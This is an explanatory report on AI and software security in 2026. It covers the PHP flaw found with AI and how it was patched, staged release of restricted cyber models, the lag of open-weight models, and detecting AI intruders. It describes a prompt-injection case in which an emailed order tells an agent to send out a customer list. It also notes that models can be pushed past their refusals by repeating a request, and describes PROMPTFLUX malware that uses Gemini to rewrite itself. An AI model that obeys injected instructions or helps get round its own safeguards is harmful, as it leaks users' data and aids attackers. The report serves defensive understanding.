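Better code also wouldn't close the other ways into a network, such as a phone call to the wholesaler's help desk or the administrator password that all its PCs share. Safe defaults could help with the shared password. For example, the software for managing PCs could give each one a different password unless the IT staff chose otherwise.

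### Flaws in the software that runs AI

Companies that adopt AI agents also install new programs to run them, which have flaws of their own. Some serve the models, while others, called orchestration frameworks, connect a model to databases, email and other tools. Help Net Security reports that Google's threat researchers counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws were in orchestration frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise. The count rose partly because people who search for flaws took more interest in this software.

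These frameworks are attractive targets because they often run code by design and hold the passwords for other systems. A flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, let attackers take over the machine and steal its access keys. A memory-safe language would not prevent many of the flaws. Of the 212 that the researchers counted in model-serving software in 2026, nearly a quarter came from server-side request forgery or from interfaces that did not require a login. Attackers are confirmed to have exploited only a handful of the flaws in AI software so far. They have also targeted its supply chain, the outside components it depends on, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

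Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Suppose the wholesaler uses an agent to process emailed orders, and one email contains a line telling the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent receives both its real instructions and the email as text, and no current model separates the two reliably. There may be no faulty line of code to fix. The wholesaler can limit the damage by giving the agent access to stock levels but not to the customer list, and by requiring a person to approve any message to a new address.

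## Whether fixes reach running systems in time

A fix protects a company only once it is running on the company's machines. The software's maker has to write, test and release the fix, and the company then has to learn that it needs the fix, try it out and install it. Fixes for two flaws in PHP, a free programming language for building websites, went through all these steps between 2024 and late 2026. Because PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, many outsiders were watching, and their records show how long most of the steps took.

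### From a suspected flaw to a fix

Both flaws concern how PHP manages memory, as The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains. In the first, a visitor's request could use up PHP's allotted memory at a moment that left half-prepared data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. In the second, PHP could keep using memory that had belonged to an earlier request after a serious error. Either flaw could let an outsider run code on the server without a password. On one common type of server, the first attack worked before any of the website's own code ran, so the site's owner could not prevent it by programming carefully.

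A developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024 while repairing something else. Nobody could find a practical way to attack it, and every proposed fix had a drawback. Some would have broken existing websites, some would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others required changes to many add-ons maintained by other people. The security team needed consensus and could not reach it, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, calls this delay a "structural failure".

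AI then greatly shortened one step. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August reported a working attack based on the 2024 problem. The consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person still chose where the model should look. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the attack to Calif's audit.

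OpenAI's researchers reported the same root cause on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Wiz found both flaws independently. If several teams can find the same flaw within two weeks, an attacker with a similar model could probably find it too. The evidence is weaker because Calif and OpenAI were part of the same programme and probably used similar tools.

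The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Calif had produced the attack in about a sixth of that time. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, OpenAI said the fix took this long because it required major changes to PHP's engine. The Foundation used AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch. A model could perhaps have drafted all the competing fixes quickly, but someone would still have had to decide which drawback PHP's users should accept.

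The people who could make that decision were also handling other reports. Between 1 July and the release, the security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

### A leak before the release

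PHP's developers kept the flaws secret while they worked, but gave the patches early to companies that distribute PHP. Those companies could then prepare their own packages so that customers could update on the day of the release, which PHP had planned for 22 October at 14:00 UTC.

Somebody outside the group already knew about the flaws by then. One of Amazon's honeypots (decoy computers that record attacks) logged an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. The attacker may have had a leaked report or found the flaws independently.

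On 20 October the two CVE numbers began to circulate on internet forums, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the Foundation's account of what happened next. At about 20:00 UTC Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. At 07:41 the next morning the security company Chainguard released software images containing the fix, more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could now compare the repaired program with the old one while most users still had nothing to install.

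OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a security company's report on its own honeypots, records the first suspicious request at 21:57 on 20 October, about two hours after the video appeared and 16 hours before the fix. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the video helped.

Giving more companies advance notice helps more customers to update at once, but it makes a leak more likely. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 companies and 63% with 100. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI has since proposed for flaws in widely used software. Maintainers would decide who gets advance notice based on how far an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation would get only the details its job requires.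 AI models would also try to get round the draft fix and search for similar flaws elsewhere. That could prevent a second emergency, but it adds work before the release and doesn't help customers to install the fix.

### The first days after the release

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the release. Its chief executive, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, put the number at tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions later. These figures are a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one attacker can send many requests. But an owner who waited until the next morning was too late to avoid the first wave.

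Installing the fix took several steps. *PHP2Shell*, a guide from another security company, Hacktron, advises owners to list every program that uses PHP, including old internal tools. They then have to check which PHP version produces their web pages, because the command line can show a different one. After the update, they must restart every PHP process, since a running process may keep using the old code. An AI agent could help with all of these steps, especially the list, but it would need access to every server, and the owner might not know about some of them.

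Many owners could not start patching immediately. Customers who rent space on a shared server had to wait for the hosting company. Others needed patches from several suppliers and had to test each one, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* reports that Japan's computer emergency team advised testing the new version thoroughly and then installing it promptly. An owner with a complicated website would have had trouble doing both.

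PHP also published settings that owners could change while they waited. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) warns that these block only particular routes of attack and do not make a server safe. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not fix a system quickly to consider taking it offline. The Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services did so. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own guidance on the flaws. Taking a system offline stops the attack, but the public loses the service in the meantime.

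Some owners then struggled to confirm that they were safe. Linux distributors often add a fix to an older version of a program without changing its version number, so a repaired server can look vulnerable from outside. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that external scans produced both false positives and false negatives.

On 23 October PHP announced another flaw that it had not yet fixed, although Cybernews' *PHP’s nightmare is far from over* notes that only sites with unusual settings were at risk. Less than a month after the first emergency, PHP released a new set of security updates, so every owner had to patch again. One of the updates fixed 18 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, some of which PHP considered as dangerous as the October pair, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

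### Millions of attempts and few known break-ins

About three weeks after the release, Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. By then, the security company Sophos had announced a break-in at a customer and, on 22 October, withdrawn the claim after further analysis, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that most of the public exploits, many of them written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems. One reason is address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's code and data in different places in memory each time it starts. An attacker who wants the program to jump to a particular instruction must first find out where it is. AI may therefore have shortened the time to the first attempt much more than the time to the first success.

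Better exploits followed, including one from VulnCheck that worked against several PHP releases with a common memory protection switched on. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports the first confirmed success by real attackers, on a honeypot belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi. The attackers read part of the server's memory and used what they learned to run a command.

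The low number of confirmed break-ins has several possible explanations. The attack was harder than it first appeared, so the experts who concluded that the threat had been overblown may be right. But many owners had also patched their servers, put filters in front of them or switched them off, and some break-ins may still be undiscovered.

### Why some sources count days and others months

PHP was unusual because news coverage pushed owners to act. Several organisations track far more flaws, and their figures seem to contradict each other.

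Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security. That is about 18 a month, up from 11. The monthly number of new CVEs more than doubled over those eight months, and attackers have so far exploited only 0.23% of the flaws published this year. That percentage will rise somewhat, because attackers had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws published in August.

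Google thinks most of the growth comes from n-days. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11, which accounts for only about three of the seven extra flaws. Its researchers suggest that AI may be helping attackers turn published fixes into exploits, but they do not measure this.

One of Google's cases concerns BeyondTrust, whose products let staff control computers remotely. In a defensive search, Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in them that allowed an outsider to run commands without logging in. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven. The attackers gained higher privileges, copied data and installed malware. A customer who took a week to install the fix could have been attacked by all six groups.

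VulnCheck found less cause for alarm. In the first half of 2026, it could confirm exploitation of 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws it attributes to AI-assisted discovery, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The rate for all flaws was about the same. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could easily be 50% lower or higher.

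VulnCheck's 1.3% is not comparable with Google's 0.23% because the two companies keep different lists. VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its list in six months, including flaws from earlier years, while Google counted 141 in eight months.

The sources differ even more on speed:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time to exploit, relative to the fix | −7 days |
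| VulnCheck | Median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation | 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Verizon | Median time for organisations to finish patching | 43 days, up from 32 |

Verizon measures defenders, so its figure answers a different question. The gap between the other two comes largely from which flaws each counts and how it averages them. Suppose that investigators first see attackers exploiting ten flaws during the same six months, and that exploitation began this many days after each flaw's publication:

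−60, −20, 0, 5, 40, 120, 200, 400, 700, 1,500

The median of these invented figures is 80 days and the mean is about 289. A study that counted only the flaws exploited within 100 days would include just the first five, with a mean of −7 days and a median of zero, even though the attackers are the same. A mean is also sensitive to extreme cases, so one zero-day that an attacker used secretly for a year can pull it far below zero.

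VulnCheck's median covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and nearly 99% of flaws are not on its list. The median therefore does not support the claim by Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, that half of all flaws are now first exploited within 80 days.

The fall from 120 days to 80 does not show that the fastest attackers have become faster. The share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200. A growing supply of new flaws can lower the median even if no attacker gets faster. If attackers in the example also exploited four new flaws, each at 50 days, the median would fall from 80 to 50 even though they exploited the original ten no sooner.

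An organisation that always took Verizon's 43 days to fix a flaw would have been too slow for at least 40% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data, because attackers exploited about 200 of nearly 500 within 31 days. The gap between Verizon's 43 days and VulnCheck's 80 therefore does not show that defenders usually finish in time. A late fix does not always lead to a break-in, because the first victim is usually somebody else, but automated attacks make delay more dangerous. Verizon's figure also rose from 32 days to 43, even though AI tools for defenders improved over the same period.

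### What the counts leave out

All these sources count only exploitation that somebody noticed. Skilled spies try to leave no trace, and many victims keep too few logs to reconstruct what happened. This year's figures will change if investigators later discover attacks that took place this year.

Sources also disagree about what counts as exploitation. Exploitation of the PHP flaws began four days before the fix if the attempt on Amazon's honeypot counts, but after the fix if only a confirmed success counts. OffSeq's decoys cannot resolve this disagreement because they only imitate PHP, so no exploit could have worked on them.

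Break-ins that a fix prevented are also missing from the data. Suppose 1,000 companies use a vulnerable program, and attackers try all of them and can break into one in ten of those without the fix. If 900 companies install it in time, there will be ten break-ins instead of 100, but no database will show the 90 that were prevented. If AI helps a software maker remove a flaw before anyone attacks it, the data will look the same as if no attacker would ever have used that flaw.

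Records of who found a flaw are also incomplete. CVE entries have no standard way to record that AI found a flaw, and Google points out that cloud companies often fix flaws found by AI on their own servers without requesting a CVE. Half of the flaws that Google credits AI with finding let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their AI systems, so it is weak evidence that AI is naturally better at finding dangerous flaws.

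### Automatic updates

Software that updates itself can install fixes without waiting for a person. The program regularly checks for a new version, verifies its digital signature to confirm the update is genuine, and installs it. Phones and browsers already work this way. Companies are more reluctant to let their servers update themselves, because other programs on a server may depend on the old version.

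A faulty update sent to every machine at once can do widespread damage, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Companies usually guard against this by installing an update on a few machines first, checking for problems, and continuing in stages. An AI agent could run the tests, read the error logs and decide whether to proceed or go back to the old version. But staging takes time. If a company had spread the PHP update over two days, its last servers would have remained vulnerable through the millions of attempts that Cloudflare recorded. A filter that blocks the known attack can protect the waiting servers for some of that time, unless the attacker finds another route.

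Google's researchers advise companies to prioritise fixes, starting with those for flaws that attackers are using. Suppose a company receives 1,000 fixes a year, attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws, and one installation in 200 causes an outage. Only two or three of the fixes would address flaws that attackers exploit, but installing all of them would cause five outages. The real number of important fixes is probably higher, because attackers prefer the popular programs that companies tend to run.

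Prioritising fixes helps only if the warning comes early enough. BeyondTrust's customers had at most four days, and nobody outside Amazon seems to have known about the 17 October attempt on PHP until after the fix was out. For a web shop, five short outages caused by bad updates are probably better than one break-in that takes weeks to repair, so it makes sense to install updates automatically if the company can quickly undo a bad one. A hospital whose monitors might stop during an outage has more reason to test updates first.

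OpenAI has suggested continuously scanning the whole internet for vulnerable systems and either warning their owners or patching the systems automatically. It also asks whether governments and operators should exploit vulnerabilities to enter and repair machines that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. This would reach forgotten servers, but if a repair broke one, there might be nobody who knew how to restore it. A scanner able to patch strangers' machines would also be a valuable target for intruders.

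### Equipment that gets no updates

Faster installation does not help if no one makes a fix. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supports, according to Tom's Hardware, and about 7.7% of PHP sites still used version 5, whose support ended in 2018. Some of these installations can still get fixes, because some Linux distributors repair old versions for their customers. PHP also made an exception and published source code with minimal fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but nothing for older versions. Owners who updated to the repaired version of PHP 8.2 in October had about ten weeks before support for that branch ended on 31 December.

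Owners often keep an old version of software because their website will not run on a newer one. AI could make converting the site much faster, as it did with Bun's move to Rust, but someone would still have to test the converted site.

The owner of a device usually can't do even that. Card says the few confirmed PHP break-ins mainly involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages anyone on the internet could reach. If a firewall contains PHP, its owner has to wait for the manufacturer to release an update, as with Heartbleed. Owners of household devices such as routers and cameras also depend on the manufacturer, and many never check whether an update exists. Attackers use such devices in large numbers. In one of the failed PHP attacks that Sophos recorded, the attacker tried to install what was probably a variant of Mirai, malware that became known in 2016 for taking over household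 devices and using them to overwhelm websites with traffic.

Operators of factories and power stations may be unable to install a fix until they next stop the machinery. If a plant shuts down once a year, a fix released on a random day waits six months on average, however quickly AI helped to write it. Operators also have good reason to be cautious, because a faulty update to a controller could stop production or disable a safety function.

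If equipment cannot be patched, the remaining option is to keep intruders away from it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, advised organisations that could not patch PHP to isolate the affected applications from public networks. A factory can do the same with an old controller by placing it behind a firewall that passes only the few commands the controller needs, though the factory then has to keep the firewall up to date.

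## How long defenders keep a head start

Slow repairs would do less harm if attackers had to wait for the strongest AI models. AI companies try to delay attackers through staged release, in which vetted defenders get a new model first and everyone else gets a version that refuses advanced attack work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and block any that look like hacking.

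### Who gets the strongest models first

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 launch partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much.

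In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

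On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for approved security teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the new levels of access and a test of Claude Opus 5.5 under three sets of safeguards. The model made 50 attempts at multi-step attacks under each set:

| Access | Who can get it | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
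|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams protecting their own systems, open-source maintainers, some researchers | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised test attacks | 0 | 34 |
| Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | No result given | No result given |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within days, but a Red Team review can take weeks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet applicants for Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members move to that level automatically. Most users must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse.

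Two days later Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program for the control systems behind power grids, water supplies and transport. Anthropic (2026) promises the defenders of these systems access to its models, threat research and on-site engineers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, counts 11 partners. According to Mynavi News' *日立、Anthropicの重要インフラ向けサイバー防衛プログラムに参画* (2026), operators get Claude through security companies and suppliers they already trust, and Hitachi contributes its knowledge of control systems.

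OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which began in May. Its most capable model at the time, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available only for specialised work under controlled conditions, CyberScoop reported. In August OpenAI split access into two levels. According to Morris in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*, Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work, while Daybreak Red offers specialised models for riskier research. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, handles exploit-development requests that general models often refuse.

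Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak that helped uncover the PHP flaws, provides open-source projects with engineers as well as an AI model. The security company Trail of Bits gives selected maintainers a week of an engineer's time, and OpenAI says engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The engineers help with the shortage of reviewers, but a week is little time for a project with a large backlog.

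### How far behind open-weight models are

Staged release cannot hold back an attacker who has an equally strong open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The defenders' lead therefore lasts, at most, roughly until such a model appears.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of this delay. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. For each one, AISI looked for the leading closed model that performed about equally well, then counted the months between the two releases. It concluded that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

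The first test used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding flaws and writing exploits, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for cyber work, so DeepSeek V4-Pro probably lagged behind the strongest models by more than seven months on long attacks. AISI gives this test less weight because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

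The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show how the models would perform against a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the lag may be slightly shorter than it appears. The safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it complied when AISI repeated the request a few times.

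If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in ability it had measured. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and might release them without safeguards.

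AISI and its American counterpart have since tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. One benchmark measured how far it could get in exploiting 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and failed the hardest levels, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. It helped with exploits and attacks without objection. Moonshot AI released it only a few months after Mythos Preview, so its result fits a lag of 4 to 7 months, but also a longer one.

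### Whether small models already find the same flaws

Defenders' lead may be much shorter for finding flaws than for carrying out attacks. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, argues that cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had presented as new. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving several of these models the code in which Mythos Preview had found two of its best-known vulnerabilities.

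The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an outsider take full control of the machine. Fort gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the faulty function and told them that some of its data came from the network. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The second was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It was harder because it depends on comparisons that give the wrong answer when two numbers are about two billion apart. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole chain of errors. Qwen3 32B had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

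Mythos Preview searched whole programs, while Fort's models received only the relevant code, sometimes with hints. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares Fort's tests to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack, and the essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the same objection. Fort accepts that his tests do not show that small models can find the flaws unaided, but says a well-designed system would pick out suspicious code for them.

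A later test supports the objection. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. At that rate, a model checking a program with 10,000 functions, 20 of them faulty, would raise more than 300 false alarms for every real flaw. The rate is probably lower for ordinary code, which looks less suspicious than a recently repaired function. A system that tests each suspected flaw, as Mozilla's does, would discard most of the false alarms, though the testing takes extra resources.

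Complete systems provide better evidence than Fort's experiment. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer program. AISLE uses models from several companies, including Anthropic, so its record does not show what small models can do alone. But depthfirst also found its 21 flaws in FFmpeg without Mythos Preview. Skilled attackers could probably build similar systems, so defenders may have had little or no lead in finding flaws.

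The lead in writing exploits looks more substantial. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split them across 15 requests. None of Fort's models proposed this, though some suggested shorter attacks that he did not test.

### Which organisations can finish in time

A lead of four months gives defenders about 120 days to find a flaw, write a fix and install it, and a lead of seven months gives them about 210.

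Either lead is long enough for a company like Mozilla, which within weeks fixed the flaws it found with Mythos Preview, and whose browser updates itself. Cloud companies that run their own software are in a similar position.

Companies that install other makers' software have much less time to spare. PHP's fix took 71 days. An organisation that then took 43 days to install it, Verizon's median, would finish on day 114. Even if someone had found the flaw on the first day of a four-month lead, that would leave only about a week, and half of organisations take longer than the median to install fixes.

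Most factories and power stations would install fixes too late to benefit from the head start. If a fix takes 71 days and a plant stops its machinery once a year, the chance that the next stop comes after the fix is ready but before the lead ends is about 14% with a four-month lead and 39% with a seven-month lead. Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* quotes the AI scientist Dan Hendrycks as saying that such systems often go years without updates. State-backed intruders have also spent years gaining footholds in critical systems, according to Anthropic, and fixing the original flaw would not remove those footholds.

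Many open-source projects also need longer to fix flaws, since most of those Anthropic had reported to maintainers by May still had no known fix in November. Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems by July, but Anthropic admits the project has not yet reduced the risk enough.

An organisation's lead also depends on when it got access. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview seven months after its announcement, Glasswing's first members would have had a lead of seven months, those who joined in June about five, and a team admitted in October only one. If the open-weight model arrived after four months, the October team would have had no lead. Later members still benefit from repairs that their suppliers made earlier, and each new model gives vetted defenders another lead. But if each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed, defenders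 also have to begin another round of repairs.

### Objections and the developers' replies

Staged release leaves out most of the organisations that need help. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had offered access to just over 200 companies and governments, some of which had lobbied for it for two months. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

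Access for organisations outside the United States also depends on the US government. In June it suspended access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, under its export-control rules. When it relented, Anthropic restored access to a set of US organisations.

Both developers have responded with wider access and money. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, and Anthropic is helping other companies build the model into their security products. Users of these products might receive a suggested fix but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much safer than direct access. Mboizi reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (2026) that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion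 in subsidised access, training and technical support over six months, with priority for defenders who have few resources.

Such products suit small firms better than credits do. The wholesaler could apply for Defense Access, but its only security specialist would still have to run the searches and deal with the results. A supplier that already manages the wholesaler's PCs could do that work for many customers at once. Poorer countries have received fewer firm commitments. Anthropic says it intends to extend Glasswing's geographical reach much further, but gives no date.

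Refusals can also hinder legitimate defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in. Defense Access lets a company analyse malware and confirm that a flaw is real, but in Anthropic's test it blocked most of the multi-step attacks. A company that wants to test whether an AI intruder could cross its network therefore needs Red Team Access, which individual researchers cannot get. Anthropic says that its public models still review code, sort alerts and find flaws in source code that the user owns, and that it is working to reduce mistaken refusals. OpenAI says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", though its most capable cyber models also require approval.

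Defenders' lead could shrink if other developers copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. This is usually much cheaper than developing those abilities from scratch. Safeguards that block attack work should make attack abilities harder to copy, but they probably do not protect the general programming skill that attacks require.

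Theft could end the lead at once. Anthropic can notice the misuse of a partner's stolen login and close the account, but it cannot withdraw the model from someone who steals its weights, the parameters that make it work, because they can run it on their own computers.

An attacker who bypasses the safeguards on the public Opus 5.5 would not need to steal the restricted Mythos 5.1. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on Anthropic's test of multi-step attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's blocking test does not measure how often an attacker who disguises a request would succeed.

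Anthropic does not expect to keep such abilities from attackers for long. It says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

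## Detecting and expelling an AI intruder

If other developers match the restricted models within months, some capable intruders will reach networks whose owners have not yet installed the fixes. Those owners can still limit the damage if they detect and remove the intruder early. Detection also helps against break-ins that no software fix would prevent, such as those using a stolen password, because defenders may notice what the intruder does after logging in.

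### Signatures, unusual behaviour and decoys

The oldest method of detection looks for signatures, the known traces of earlier attacks. A signature can be the fingerprint of a malicious file, an internet address that attackers have used, or a characteristic sequence of bytes. Checking for one is quick, but it works only if somebody has seen the attack before. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect AI to weaken this method most, because a model can write new code for each attack. In 2025 Google documented PROMPTFLUX, malware that asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. Malware that alters itself is an old idea, but building it used to take specialists.

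Behavioural detection flags departures from normal activity on a network. At the wholesaler, a warehouse PC normally connects to the stock database and a printer. If it tries to reach the server that controls the virtual machines, the attempt is worth an alert even if the PC contains no malicious file. This approach has worked well against people who break in using a system's own tools, since they develop habits that defenders can learn. An AI intruder may vary its methods more, and its activity may resemble that of the AI agents that companies now use to manage their own machines.

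Defenders can also plant decoys. The wholesaler could put a false administrator password in an old setup script, or run a fake backup server. No employee has a reason to use either, so almost any attempt deserves attention. Honeypots on the open internet recorded early attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, and decoys inside a network can reveal an intruder who has already got in. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to fund decoys designed for AI agents, partly because little is known about how such agents behave in real attacks. Decoys don't work if the intruder recognises them or never comes across them.

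### Why false alarms limit detection

Intrusions are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that the wholesaler's machines log a million events a day, and that on one particular day 20 of them are the work of an intruder. The detector flags 90% of the intruder's events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones:

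share of alerts that are real = 18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the wholesaler's only security specialist would need about 170 hours to check one day's alerts. On most days there is no intruder, so every alert is false.

The table shows what happens if the detector improves in different ways.

| Intruder's events flagged | Harmless events flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
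|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Catching more of the intruder's events barely changes the specialist's workload, but cutting false alarms makes the alerts usable. The usual way to cut them is to flag only very unusual events, which lets a careful intruder do more without being flagged. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists false alarms among the main weaknesses of fixed rules and thresholds, along with blind spots and slow reactions to new attacks.

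### How AI sorts alerts and isolates machines

A language model can do much of the checking. Typically, the model receives an alert with context such as what the machine normally does, who was logged in, and whether the IT staff had planned a change. It dismisses the alert or passes it to a person with a short explanation. Suppose the wholesaler's model dismisses 98% of the false alerts but also 10% of the real ones. About 20 false alerts and 16 real ones would remain, which the specialist could check in six hours.

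The two lost alerts would not matter much here, because the other 16 lead to the same intruder. They would matter if the intruder had triggered only one or two alerts.

A model can also look for related alerts. If the wholesaler has 450 machines, the 1,000 false alerts average about two per machine. An intruder who triggers 18 alerts from two PCs makes both stand out, even if no single alert looks serious. False alerts also cluster, though, for example on the PCs of IT staff, so someone still has to check for an innocent explanation.

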